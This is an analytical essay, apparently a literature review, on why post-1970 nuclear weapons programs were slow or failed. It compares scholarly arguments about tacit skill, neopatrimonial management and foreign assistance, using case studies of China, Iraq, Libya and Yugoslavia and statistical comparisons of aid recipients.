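The most serious challenge to the skill thesis at that stage comes from R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied how twenty countries had developed gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. He argues that nearly all states could build the basic type, which dates from the 1960s, without foreign assistance or materials that export controls could block. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thinks that access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, because the requirements for a weapon have stayed the same while states' own abilities have steadily grown.

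Kemp mainly criticized nonproliferation policy. MIT News reported his finding that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programs, and Kemp suggests that governments may have to return to institutions that deal with states' motives for wanting the bomb. In LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British diplomat Peter Jenkins agreed that controls are porous and thought the proposal deserved serious debate. But he noted that the question had divided American nuclear experts since 1945, and he doubted that one article would settle it.

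Kemp's evidence can be read as consistent with tacit knowledge being important. The growing national abilities he describes are largely the skills of machinists, electricians and engineers who learned their trades in ordinary industry, which MacKenzie and Spinardi had already named as a source of tacit knowledge for weapons work. On this reading, the fourteen countries did need practiced people, and had them at home. Kemp's history does undermine the idea that the necessary skills exist only inside earlier nuclear programs and have to pass from one to the next in person. This matters for policy because a government can watch or hire away a few dozen weapons specialists, but not the skilled workforce of another country's ordinary industry.

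Iran's experience shows how small a missing skill can be. Carrigan relates that the Iranians had the materials and plenty of information when an alarming number of their centrifuges destroyed themselves. Their engineers eventually traced the fault to the way technicians handled parts during assembly. By then they had lost a number of machines and probably some weeks. No document had warned them about the problem, so the knowledge was tacit in MacKenzie and Spinardi's sense. But once they found the mistake, they could write down the remedy for the technicians to follow.

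Kemp's argument addresses only part of the debate, because a country that can make a centrifuge still has to run large numbers of them reliably and then turn the product into a weapon. And if technology had stopped holding states back by the 1980s, it cannot explain why North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006 or why Libya never built one. Kemp points to motives instead, but by Hymans's count both countries had committed to building a bomb decades earlier.

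### A country with documents but no experienced people

If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a government that has a complete set of plans but employs nobody who has done the work will have scientists who understand the plans fairly quickly and avoid some of their predecessors' dead ends, but it will run into trouble in the workshops. The project will need far more people than managers planned for, early attempts will fail for reasons the documents do not mention, and the finished weapon will differ from the original.

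How long a state takes to acquire the skill should depend mainly on what its workers can already do. A state with a civil nuclear industry and good engineering firms already has much of the necessary skill from other work, whereas Libya, which lacked both, could make little use of what it bought. A state like Libya would gain less from more documents than from a few years of training for its own people in foreign laboratories. Hiring experienced foreigners might be quicker still, but few appear to have been available. Carrigan notes that the mass exodus of Soviet weapons scientists to aspiring nuclear states, which American officials feared after 1991, never took place.

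The skill thesis predicts delay much better than it predicts failure. It also does not explain, without further assumptions, why programs begun after 1970 were slower than those of the 1950s, whose staff mostly had to acquire the same skills without a teacher. The usual assumption is that the later states started with fewer engineers and weaker industries. That could account for a slow first decade, but it is less convincing for a second or third, because tacit knowledge comes from practice, and a team that has worked on the same problem for twenty years ought to have acquired it. If it has not, the more likely reason is that somebody kept breaking up the team or stopped it from learning from its failures.

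## The view that rulers and weak institutions defeat their own programs

Hymans thinks that the person who breaks up the team is usually the ruler or somebody the ruler has put in charge. Intelligence analysts tend to treat a state's reasons for wanting the bomb as a political question and the time it will need as a technical one. Hymans, in *The puzzle of declining nuclear weapons project efficiency*, argues that the second question is political too, because it is harder to get large numbers of scientists and technicians to work with care and enthusiasm than to get the machines to run. His theory has four steps:

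1. The state has weak institutions, so no professional civil service or independent office stands between the ruler and the laboratory.
2. The ruler or one of his favorites meddles in technical matters, for instance by setting deadlines, choosing methods or dismissing people.
3. Scientists and engineers lose control over their own work, and they put protecting themselves ahead of solving problems.
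4. The work slows down or fails.

Hymans's theory links institutions to meddling at the macro level and meddling to performance at the micro level. His critics accept the micro-level link much more readily than the macro-level one.

Rulers undermine their own weapons programs without meaning to. According to Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, the harder politicians have pushed for the weapon, the less their programs have produced. Where officials have no job protection, any decision can become political, so they learn to avoid attention and blame one another. Poor results then give the ruler another reason to interfere.

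Hymans sees the same habits in Iran. He cites the management researchers Pari Namazie and Monir Tayeb, who found that the Iranian government has historically preferred political loyalty to professional qualifications, on the theory that "a loyal person can learn new skills" while a skilled person is hard to make loyal. Hiring this way weakens a government's laboratories even before anyone gives a bad order.

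Hymans attributes the slowdown after 1970 more to how the newer, mostly developing nuclear aspirants were governed than to their poverty. He relies on the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who has stressed that most developing countries struggle to build good bureaucracies even when their economies grow quickly. The economic explanation remains possible, because rich countries tend to have more engineers as well as better bureaucracies, and seventeen projects are too few to separate the two effects with confidence.

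### What good management requires

Hymans's three marks of good management (ample resources, control of one's own work and emotional commitment) draw on Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which made a similar case for the professional independence of army officers.

Hymans thinks a ruler can help a program by providing money, removing obstacles and appealing to national pride, which he calls inspiration and facilitation. The harm comes from "intrusive command and control", when the ruler also tries to direct the work. A ruler who funds a program generously can therefore still damage it by dictating the schedule. Hymans also thinks that nationalist feeling can partly make up for poor organization. This is one reason he opposes bombing nuclear sites or assassinating scientists, since such attacks can strengthen the staff's commitment to a badly managed program.

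Many recent rulers have relied on greed and fear to motivate their scientists. Hymans believes that this alienates people whose best work comes from professional pride. His theory chapter cites both sides of a 1999 dispute in the *Psychological Bulletin* over whether outside rewards weaken the interest people already take in a task. That research concerned motivation in general, so the evidence about weapons scientists has to come from the history of the programs.

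The Soviet program shows that fear alone does not ruin a project. Stalin's scientists had good reason to be afraid, yet they finished in four years. Hymans quotes the historian David Holloway, who found that the physicists' autonomy survived inside the administrative system that ran the project. If Holloway is right, control over one's own work matters more than personal security. This makes the theory harder to apply from a distance, because outsiders can see that a regime terrorizes people much more easily than they can see who controls the work in its laboratories.

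### China under Mao

Hymans chose China because it is the hardest case for his argument. He accepts that Mao's China was, on the whole, a neopatrimonial state, yet it tested a bomb in 1964. He dates the start of the project to 1955, nine years before the test. The Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies, 1958-1972* (2012) dates the leadership's decision to May 1958, which would cut the time to about six years and make China as fast as Britain or France.

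His explanation has two parts. One is Nie Rongzhen, the military leader who directed the scientific side of China's defense effort. In McAllister and colleagues, Hymans describes him as a brilliant manager and shrewd political survivor who protected his scientists and engineers from party interference. Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, draws a similar lesson from the book, writing in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2013) that Nie was free to use his staff's nationalism and professionalism. That freedom corresponds to the second and third of Hymans's marks.

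The other part is a struggle inside the Communist Party between Mao's faction, which wanted to run the state through personal authority, and President Liu Shaoqi's, which favored rules and regular administration. Hymans reports that the nuclear program made exceptional progress when Liu's faction was dominant and ran into trouble when Mao's was. The party was still following the Soviet model of bureaucratic communism, which Huntington had described as a variation on the western European state, and it restrained Mao just long enough to get the bomb. The Nautilus Institute document independently records that the two factions disagreed about military modernization and the nuclear program, but this does not show that their disagreement set the program's pace.

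Mao won the struggle when he launched the Cultural Revolution in the mid-1960s. Hymans told Keck that politics then took precedence over science, that the program quickly deteriorated, and that China needed about a decade after Mao's death to recover. Nie remained head of the defense science commission until 1975, according to NDU Press (2015). If the program declined while he was still in office, even a gifted manager needed some protection from the political system above him, which supports the macro level of the theory. However, the decline cannot have been immediate, because China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, about a year into the Cultural Revolution and less than three years after its first nuclear test.

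Foreign knowledge, as well as a well-run program, may help explain China's success. However, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) holds that Americans who credit imitation and theft underestimate China's capacity for independent innovation, and *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* treats Soviet help as limited and eventually a hindrance. Hymans also wrote before some newer histories were published, including Hui Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025), which Zhao (2026) reviewed in *The Bomb Is Back*. Scholars can compare Zhang's account with Hymans's.

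### Neopatrimonial states that succeeded

In McAllister and colleagues, Fuhrmann finds Hymans's micro-level argument persuasive and his macro-level argument much less so. Respect for scientists does seem to make programs efficient, he writes, but it does not always come from a state's institutions. He considers Stalin's Soviet Union a neopatrimonial regime, yet it ran the second most efficient project in history. China also respected its scientists, at least until its first test. Fuhrmann does not think these cases refute Hymans, but he wants to know why a state's institutions match its treatment of scientists in some countries and not in others.

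Hymans answers that institutions create strong tendencies, which exceptional people or circumstances can offset or make worse. Nie offset them in China, and Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel made them worse in Iraq. Hymans also objects that Fuhrmann ignores the spectrum between the two types of state, since Hymans's explanation of Maoist China depends on movement along it. For the Soviet Union, he relies on Huntington's view that its bureaucratic communism belonged to the European family of states, which would put the country nearer the legal-rational end than Fuhrmann does.

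Hymans's answer is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test. He examined China closely because it looked like an exception, and he found a legal-rational faction at work. A determined historian would find such a faction in most governments. To test the theory properly, a researcher would have to classify a state's institutions before knowing how its weapons program turned out.

Kampani thinks the evidence shows more political interference in China's bomb project than in Iraq's, yet China's succeeded. Hymans can reply that Nie absorbed much of that interference before it reached the laboratories. Kampani also mentions China's submarine-launched missile. Mao's politics badly damaged that project, and it took nearly two more decades after his death, even though institutions were stronger by then and foreign technology was easier to get. Hymans estimates that recovery took about a decade,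 which would explain only about half of that delay.

Fuhrmann also leaves open why rulers meddle at all if meddling keeps them from getting the bomb. Hymans answers that weak institutions permit and even encourage it. That explains why nobody stops the ruler, but it explains less about why he lets his institutions stay weak.

### Rulers who cannot supervise

In *Unclear Physics* (2016), which compares Iraq and Libya, the University of Oslo political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that personalist dictators weaken the state's formal institutions to concentrate power in their own hands. This helps them stay in office longer but makes the state inefficient. Such a dictator can easily decide to seek nuclear weapons, but he has already damaged the offices that could have planned, carried out and reviewed the work. She summarized the book in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the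 Bomb*, published in War on the Rocks.

*Unclear Physics* draws on archives, fieldwork in the Middle East and interviews with scientists and decision makers from Iraq and Libya, according to the Wilson Center. People inside the two regimes described confusion, though from outside the leaders seemed to be in control. Neither Saddam nor Gaddafi knew anything about nuclear science, and their scientists chose what to tell them. Both leaders eventually realized this and tried to get better information, with mixed results. The scientists did not always know what their leaders wanted. Iraqi scientists joked that they worked in "unclear physics", which gave the book its title.

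In *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, an extract published by CISAC, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Saddam fragmented the Iraqi state, while Gaddafi did more harm by dismantling Libya's. In both countries, weak institutions made micromanagement very costly and oversight difficult. She also cites research finding that personalist dictators are more likely than other rulers to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them.

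### Where the two accounts part

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer agree that weak institutions cause slow and failed programs, but they disagree about how. Hymans thinks the damage comes from the ruler's interference, which strong institutions would have prevented. Braut-Hegghammer writes that nuclear scientists in both countries managed their programs most of the time "without interference from the regime principal". She attributes the damage to the lack of a working organization around the scientists, including anyone able to check on them.

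Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer would disagree about a dictator who has wrecked his civil service but leaves his scientists alone. Hymans would expect the project to do fairly well if it had money and committed staff. Braut-Hegghammer would expect it to drift, because nobody could coordinate the work or notice that it was failing. Kampani believes that Iraq between 1981 and 1987 was such a case, since Saddam left the scientists alone and they achieved little. Hymans disagrees, saying that Saddam always kept the scientists under threat, and that the work went well for a while anyway because an Israeli air strike had aroused their national pride.

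Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about Kamel's effect on the Iraqi program. Hymans thinks Kamel ruined it, while Braut-Hegghammer thinks the program was beginning to make some progress by the late 1980s. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans calls the belief that Iraq was close to a bomb a myth.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer treat staff shortages differently. Hymans is mainly concerned with whether scientists want to work well, while Braut-Hegghammer includes finding and training them among the things a weak state does badly. At a seminar reported by the Vienna research center VCDNP (2017), she said that Libya's initiatives stalled almost at once, mainly because the government struggled to find people. In her version of the theory, a lack of hands-on skill is therefore partly a result of how the state is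 run.

Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about Iran. In 2012 Hymans thought that the country's authoritarian management might be a greater obstacle to its program than Israeli bombs, and he recommended that other governments step aside and let Iran's leaders hold back their own program. Braut-Hegghammer calls Iran a strong state with an advanced nuclear infrastructure and considers it much more likely to get the bomb than Saudi Arabia. Hymans would not dispute that comparison, since he told Keck that Egypt, Saudi Arabia and others in the region would probably need at least a decade and more likely two or three. But his view of Iran gives officials less reason to worry about its program than hers does.

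According to the VCDNP report's summary, she said both programs failed mainly because neither leader made nuclear weapons his top priority, and then introduced state capacity as a crucial variable. Her article in War on the Rocks emphasizes capacity almost exclusively. Both reasons can be true, since a ruler who cared more might have protected the program from the disorder around it. But if low priority was the main cause, her cases support political will as an explanation at least as much as weak institutions.

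### Experts whom nobody checks

Kampani's main objection concerns the principal-agent problem. Hymans explains how to motivate scientists, but even highly motivated scientists can be wrong, and the ruler may not find out if the program is too secret for outside vetting.

Hymans's own book provides an extreme example from Argentina. After the Second World War, President Juan Perón recruited German and Austrian scientists and put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of his nuclear program. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had produced controlled nuclear fusion. Scientists around the world laughed, and Perón realized that he had trusted a man whom Hymans describes as part con man and part madman. Hibbs notes that Perón had alienated Argentina's scientific establishment, the people best placed to warn him. Richter had a great deal of autonomy, and no competent colleague was in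 a position to examine his claims.

The Iraqi scientists had the same problem in a less dramatic form. Kampani attributes much of their trouble before 1987 to Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led the program. Jafar insisted on his own technical choice over a proven one, compartmentalized information and limited contact between colleagues. On this reading, the authoritarian management that hurt the project came from a scientist, whose own autonomy left the people below him with very little.

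Hymans does not address this argument in his response. His theory could accommodate it, because he defines professional autonomy as something scientific and technical workers have collectively, and any working profession includes colleagues who can criticize one another. But then a ruler must both keep out of the way and make sure that his chief scientist cannot silence everyone else, and a ruler who understands no physics may not know when that is happening. This is close to Braut-Hegghammer's view that programs need oversight that weak states cannot provide.

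Kampani also complains that Hymans ignores Iraq's shortage of skilled technical staff and its weak industry. He attributes success to both scientific and industrial capacity and the legal-rational management of science and administration. He concludes that neopatrimonial rule is a necessary but insufficient condition for failure, and that a neopatrimonial state can succeed if it has inherited or partly built legal-rational structures. Hymans welcomed this conclusion as a good summary of what he had been trying to prove. But accepting it concedes a good deal, because something besides neopatrimonial rule must then separate the failures from the successes, and Kampani thinks scientific and industrial capacity is part of it.

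Kampani compares Iraq's nuclear program with its successful missile program and with its chemical and biological weapons. The difference in results is hard to explain with either institutional account. Hymans agreed that scholars should compare technologies as well as countries, but he did not explain the difference. The most likely explanation consistent with his theory is that a nuclear program needs more specialists to cooperate over more years, so bad management harms it more. Nobody in the exchange tests that idea.

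### How to measure an institution

Case studies can show that management mattered, but they are less useful for judging how much it mattered compared with money, skill or foreign pressure. Fuhrmann criticizes Hymans for paying little attention to these other factors in his studies of Iraq and China. Hymans replies that scholars had barely developed the rival explanations, apart from the one about foreign help, so arguing against them would have been pointless. He agrees that the field should now try to weigh the causes against one another.

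The available numbers on government capacity and weapons projects are poor. Hymans's crude index of government capacity runs from −1 to 2. He first reported a correlation of 0.77 between the index and the efficiency of weapons projects, then found an error and corrected it to −0.57. The minus sign means that projects tended to take less time where capacity was higher. The correction reduced the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which is the square of the correlation, from about 59 percent to about 32 percent. Hymans says the relationship is still strongly statistically significant, but about two-thirds of the variation has some other source.

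Fuhrmann lists the ten states that scored 0.5 or less on this index. Combining his list with Hymans's dates and outcomes gives a rough comparison.

| Group | States | Succeeded | Average years, successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.5 or less | Brazil, China, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria, Yugoslavia | 4 of 10 | 16.5 |
| Hymans's other projects | Britain, France, Israel, South Africa, South Korea, Soviet Union, United States | 6 of 7 | 6.5 |

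The difference in time is large, though the first average falls to 12.3 years without North Korea. The difference in success is less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide in the same direction about one time in twelve. South Korea is the only failure outside the low-scoring group. If the index is a fair measure of neopatrimonial rule, this case shows that a program can fail without it. The Soviet Union is not among the ten, though Fuhrmann calls it neopatrimonial elsewhere in the same review.

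China and India were the only low-scoring states to start before 1970, and both succeeded within ten years. Of the eight that started later, only Pakistan and North Korea succeeded, and they took far longer. If weak institutions alone explained these outcomes, low-scoring states should have done about equally badly in both periods. Two early cases are too few to prove much, but something else may also have changed around 1970, such as export controls or the kind of country seeking nuclear weapons.

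Hymans explains China by its factions, and he maintains that India in the 1960s and 1970s was a rare developing country with strong legal-rational institutions. He may well be right about India, but it scores about the same as Yugoslavia on his index, so accepting his judgment means rejecting his measurement. If India moves to the stronger group, that group has seven successes in eight and the weaker one three in nine, a gap that chance would produce only about one time in twenty-seven. The statistical support for the theory therefore depends heavily on how India is classified.

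Hymans prefers his case studies, in which he weighed many qualitative signs and relied on specialists in each country. He admits that this procedure is hard for others to repeat and allows little comparison between countries. In a 2013 chapter entitled "Stop Helping Me", the political scientist Alexander Montgomery combined parts of Polity IV, a dataset that rates countries' political systems, into an approximate measure of neopatrimonial rule and used it in statistical tests on many countries. According to Hymans, the tests support his own claim that the value of foreign help depends on the recipient's institutions, but he still wants more direct and less subjective measures. A rating of national politics also cannot show whether engineers in a particular laboratory controlled their own work. The micro-level argument, which the reviewers found most convincing, therefore still depends on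 a few histories.

Events since 2013 also test the theory, or at least how far it extends. Michael Chase, the third reviewer, suggested applying it to states that already have nuclear weapons. Hymans endorsed the idea, which he took to mean that outsiders could stay skeptical about how soon neopatrimonial states such as Pakistan and North Korea would expand or improve their arsenals. The present size of both arsenals shows that whatever slowed these programs on the way to a first weapon did not keep them from building many more.

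## The view that foreign help decides who succeeds

A state with few skilled people and weak institutions might make up for both by importing a plant along with people who know how to run it. In 2009 most research on proliferation still concentrated on why states want nuclear weapons, and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig thought scholars should pay more attention to which states can build them. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), he reported that states that received sensitive nuclear assistance were much more likely to succeed in building them.

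He gives four reasons why help should matter. A supplier can hand over a proven design for the recipient's scientists to copy. Its technicians bring tacit knowledge that a newcomer would otherwise gain by trial and error. Importing can also cost less than building an industry, especially since suppliers with a strategic motive have often charged little or nothing. And help leaves foreign governments less time to notice a program and press for its end. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built it a larger reactor and a plutonium plant, and Israel had a weapon by 1967. By the time American intelligence grasped the scale of the program, Washington had few ways left to stop it.

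### Twelve recipients

Kroenig counts three kinds of transfer as sensitive: help designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade fissile material, and help building plants that can produce it. He leaves out reactors, scientific exchanges, uranium mining, aircraft and missiles. He includes a case only if two sources confirm it, and finds twelve recipients between 1945 and 2000.

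| Recipient | First help | Suppliers | Weapon by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Yes, 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Yes, 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | No |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Yes, 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | No |
| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | No |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | No |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | No |
| Iran | 1984 | China, Pakistan | No |
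| Algeria | 1986 | China | No |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | No |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | No (first test in 2006) |

Kroenig then followed 156 states year by year with a hazard model, a statistical method that estimates how a state's circumstances change its risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year. The model allows for income, industry, rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade. Its coefficient for sensitive assistance is 2.093, which means that such help multiplies the risk by about 8.1 (*e* raised to the power 2.093). Kroenig reports this as an increase of 711 percent. When he looked only at the eighteen states with weapons programs, the factor fell to 4.4.

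Recipients also differed from other states in ways that could distort this estimate. From the year of their first help onward, they were above a threshold of industrial development in 75 percent of yearly observations, compared with 23 percent of all other observations. They faced a long-standing rival in 76 percent, compared with 27 percent. Kroenig therefore matched these observations with the most similar ones from states that had received no help. This removed most of the differences, and the estimated factor rose to almost thirteen.

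These are large effects, but they come from very few cases. Only three recipients had a weapon by 2000. Kroenig reports that his result holds if he drops any one of them but loses statistical significance if he drops any two. The standard error for states with programs implies that help could have multiplied their risk by anything from 1.1 to 17. Kroenig regards help and industry as two parts of one argument about what states are able to do, but domestic industry has the larger effect in his estimates. A state that made its own steel and could generate enough electricity had about thirty-one times the risk of a state that did not.

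Among states that tried to build nuclear weapons, a simple count does not favor foreign help. Eight of Hymans's seventeen projects belonged to states on Kroenig's list. Four of those eight succeeded, in almost eighteen years on average, compared with six of the other nine, in under six years. These figures don't show that help slowed anyone down, because states look for help when they lack something, and help can come late. North Korea's came seventeen years after Hymans's start date for its project. The case for foreign help among states that tried therefore relies heavily on statistical adjustments for what they already had at home.

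### Civil cooperation

Fuhrmann (2009) argues in *Spreading Temptation* that even ordinary civil help spreads nuclear weapons. Using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that recipients were more likely to start weapons programs and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. He includes training scientists and supplying research reactors, which many governments consider harmless, and concludes that "'Proliferation-proof' nuclear assistance does not exist."

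In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann argues that civil cooperation creates a nuclear bureaucracy and a group of trained people, which makes a weapons program look feasible to leaders who might not otherwise have considered one. Much of the equipment has both civil and military uses, so a state can also divert what it imported for peaceful purposes, sometimes decades later and under a different government. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor in the 1960s, when Iran was an ally.

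Kroenig's data do not support the claim about reactors. He tested whether states that had received foreign help with a research or power reactor were more likely to get the bomb, and found a negative relationship in every model, which was significant in some. He suggests that the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working, with states giving up weapons in return for civil technology. He and three other scholars also responded to Fuhrmann's article in an exchange of letters, published as Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

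In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth, compared states that generated nuclear electricity, or were building reactors to do so, with states that did neither. The first group was not significantly more likely to seek weapons, and its weapons programs were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that an energy program improves a state's technical abilities, but argues that it also brings political restraints. Regular purchases from foreign firms give intelligence agencies more chances to discover a parallel weapons program, and a state that depends on foreign suppliers has more to lose from sanctions. Governments worried about proliferation created many of these restraints, so he calls their fear partly a "self-defeating prophecy". *Supply to Deny*, an article in the *Journal of Global Security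 Studies*, similarly argues that research on the dangers of nuclear supply has overshadowed the usefulness of supply for nonproliferation.

Miller's finding does not settle the dispute with Fuhrmann, because a state can sign cooperation agreements, train scientists and import a research reactor without ever having a nuclear power industry.

### Help that a program cannot use

Hymans accepts that foreign help can be valuable but thinks its value depends on the recipient. He borrows the idea from general research on technology transfer, which has long found that results depend on the recipient's management and institutions. In McAllister and colleagues, he hypothesizes that well-managed weapons projects benefit greatly from foreign help, while poorly managed ones benefit far less and "may even be seriously harmed".

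Alexander Montgomery had reached a related conclusion in 2005, arguing from tacit knowledge that states without deep experience of producing nuclear weapons would still struggle after receiving help. Kroenig objected that nobody had tested this across many countries. Montgomery's 2013 chapter, "Stop Helping Me", did so using his approximate measure of neopatrimonial rule, so the result depends on how accurate that measure is. The chapter's subtitle, "When Nuclear Assistance Impedes Nuclear Programs", matches Hymans's stronger claim. Hymans counts the chapter as support for his side against Fuhrmann, who co-edited the book it appeared in.

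Yugoslavia is Hymans's main example of foreign help doing harm. It took part in Atoms for Peace and cooperated with the Soviet Union from 1956 to 1967. In Hymans's account, such contacts gave Yugoslav scientists a way to get jobs in Western Europe, and many did. When Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, after India's test, the country no longer had the people to build one. The project ended in 1987 without producing a weapon.

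Hymans attributes the departures to scientists' professional values, since the West offered better conditions for research. Kampani replies that it also offered better pay, and that it is hard to tell which mattered more. He adds that an exodus of talent is a different explanation from neopatrimonial rule. The two explanations overlap if scientists left because of how the state ran its laboratories, but showing this would require evidence of individual scientists' reasons for leaving.

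It is also hard to show that foreign training left Yugoslavia worse off than no training would have. Some of the emigrants might never have become nuclear scientists without it, so Hymans would have to show that they would have learned enough at home and stayed. The weaker claim, that Yugoslavia gained little from its foreign contacts because it could not keep the people who had those contacts, needs much less evidence.

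In McAllister and colleagues, Fuhrmann doubts that Yugoslavia was typical. He says Hymans must show that, in most of the ten states with low scores for government capacity, either help drove scientists abroad or projects with less help ran better. He thinks Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would probably have done better with more trained people. Hymans calls this an attack on a straw man, because he never claimed that help always harms badly run projects. His reply is fair to Fuhrmann's wording, but it leaves the theory compatible with help that does some good, no good or harm, so outsiders need another way to tell which to expect.

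Hymans recommends giving Atoms for Peace "a chance" because he thinks civil cooperation helps nonproliferation more often than not. Fuhrmann replies that, by this logic, suppliers should have been eager to help Bashar al-Assad's nuclear program in Syria. But Hymans wants policy tailored to each country, which would allow suppliers to refuse Assad and still help others.

### Why the studies disagree

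The disagreement is partly about what counts as help. Kroenig counts supplies of fissile material and help with building weapons or the plants that make the material. The treaties Fuhrmann studies cover almost anything a civil nuclear program might need, and Miller studies power stations. Kroenig's finding on enrichment plants and Miller's on electricity could both be true.

They also measure different outcomes. Kroenig asks whether a state got the bomb, while Fuhrmann also asks whether it started trying. Hymans asks how well a project went after a state had committed to it. Yugoslavia received civil nuclear help, started a weapons project and failed, so it fits both Fuhrmann's account of temptation and Hymans's account of poor results.

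All the estimates are difficult to interpret because suppliers do not choose recipients at random. Kroenig's earlier research found that states were more likely to give sensitive help to countries with which they shared an enemy, and such countries have a strong reason to want the bomb. Fuhrmann found that states already pursuing weapons were more likely than others to receive civil nuclear technology, so some of the help followed the decision to build instead of causing it. Statistical controls for rivalry and wealth deal with part of this problem, but they cannot capture a leader's determination, which may lead a state both to seek foreign suppliers and to persist when the work goes badly.

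Kroenig's model controls for democracy but not for how well a government works, so it treats a dictatorship with a capable civil service the same as one without. It also multiplies every recipient's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by the same factor. If Hymans is right, the estimate averages a large gain for a country such as Israel with a small gain or a loss for a country such as Libya. To find out, researchers would need to test help and institutions together, as Montgomery tried to do, but any such test is fragile because so few recipients have succeeded.

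### China after the Soviet experts left

Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union supplied China with important components for an enrichment plant and a plutonium plant and trained Chinese technicians. Kroenig describes the equipment as a loan and attributes the aid partly to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, after which Soviet leaders feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. Relations then collapsed, and the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960. China tested a bomb in October 1964.

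Kroenig's supporters can argue that China had the components and trained technicians by the time the Soviets left, and finished only four years later. Hymans's supporters can reply that a poorly managed project would have stalled without its advisers. Both may be right, since the Soviet equipment was useful only to people who could finish the plants themselves. The statistics cannot separate these explanations because Kroenig's variable records whether a state has *ever* received help, so China counts as a recipient in 1963 just as it does in 1959.

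If Chinese leaders decided to build the bomb in May 1958, as the Nautilus Institute's document indicates, the decision and the help came in the same year, so either could explain the project's speed. The evidence is clearer on the loss of resident experts, which did not stop a program that already had trained people, equipment and a protected manager, Nie Rongzhen.

### Documents, equipment, training and resident experts

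Different kinds of foreign help work in different ways, and the evidence that help matters is weakest for documents. Soviet physicists with stolen American plans still had to repeat much of the experimental work. Kroenig cites the view that Pakistan would have had great difficulty designing its weapon without Chinese plans, whereas Dennis doubts that the plans made much difference to the speed of the program. Kroenig's data cannot settle the disagreement, because all three states he lists as receiving a weapon design (Israel, Pakistan and Libya) also received help with fissile material plants.

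Nine of his twelve recipients got help with plants but no confirmed weapon design. Of those nine, only China had a weapon by 2000, and North Korea followed in 2006. The other three also received a design, and two of them succeeded. Design help might explain the difference, but suppliers may also have reserved designs for the partners they most wanted to see armed. Japan received a French plutonium plant and has made no dedicated attempt at a bomb since 1945. Libya bought both equipment and plans but ended up with neither a working industry nor a weapon.

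Almost every successful program had staff who trained abroad. French laboratories trained Israeli scientists, and France let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. According to Carrigan, five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them, J. W. de Villiers, later led the country's Atomic Energy Board. She finds the same pattern in Iraq and Iran, however, so most programs seem to need training abroad, but it does not seem to distinguish those that succeed. The contrast between South Africa and Yugoslavia suggests that whether the trainees come home matters a great deal.

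Foreign experts who live in the host country can pass on skills that a student visiting abroad may never practice. Kroenig reports that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had helped with was fully working. French builders worked in Israel for years. This seems to conflict with Carrigan's finding that successful states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Most likely, she means individual recruits, while France and China sent teams with equipment and their governments' backing. An individual recruit lacks that support, and a host without its own experts may be unable to judge him, as Perón found with Richter. Iraq's hired foreign specialists were also individual recruits.

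After 1991, thousands of Soviet weapons scientists faced unemployment, and American officials feared that states such as Libya and North Korea would hire them. In response, the US Cooperative Threat Reduction program, set up to secure Soviet weapons and materials, also gave grants to senior scientists, opened closed nuclear cities to outside business and arranged partnerships with Western companies. Carrigan reported in 2007 that many former Soviet scientists did emigrate, but to Western countries.

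The program may deserve some credit, but Carrigan notes that even after fifteen years it had made slow progress in finding scientists new work. If the program had been the only barrier, more scientists would presumably have left for the states Washington feared. Carrigan thinks few did because governments seeking the bomb prefer to train their own people. American and Russian officials watched for scientists leaving Russia but paid little attention to those arriving, and by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Carrigan wants governments to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency who is training where. This information would also help scholars, who still have no systematic record of which trainees went home and what work they did there.

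## The view that political will and outside pressure set the pace

Foreign governments can refuse to supply nuclear plants, and they can threaten, inspect or bomb programs they oppose. The strongest version of this view is that such pressure deterred the most capable states from starting, forced the rest to work in secret, and made pursuing a weapon so burdensome that some rulers lost interest. If so, later scientists could have been as skilled and well managed as those of the 1950s and still finished late or not at all.

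### Inspections and export controls

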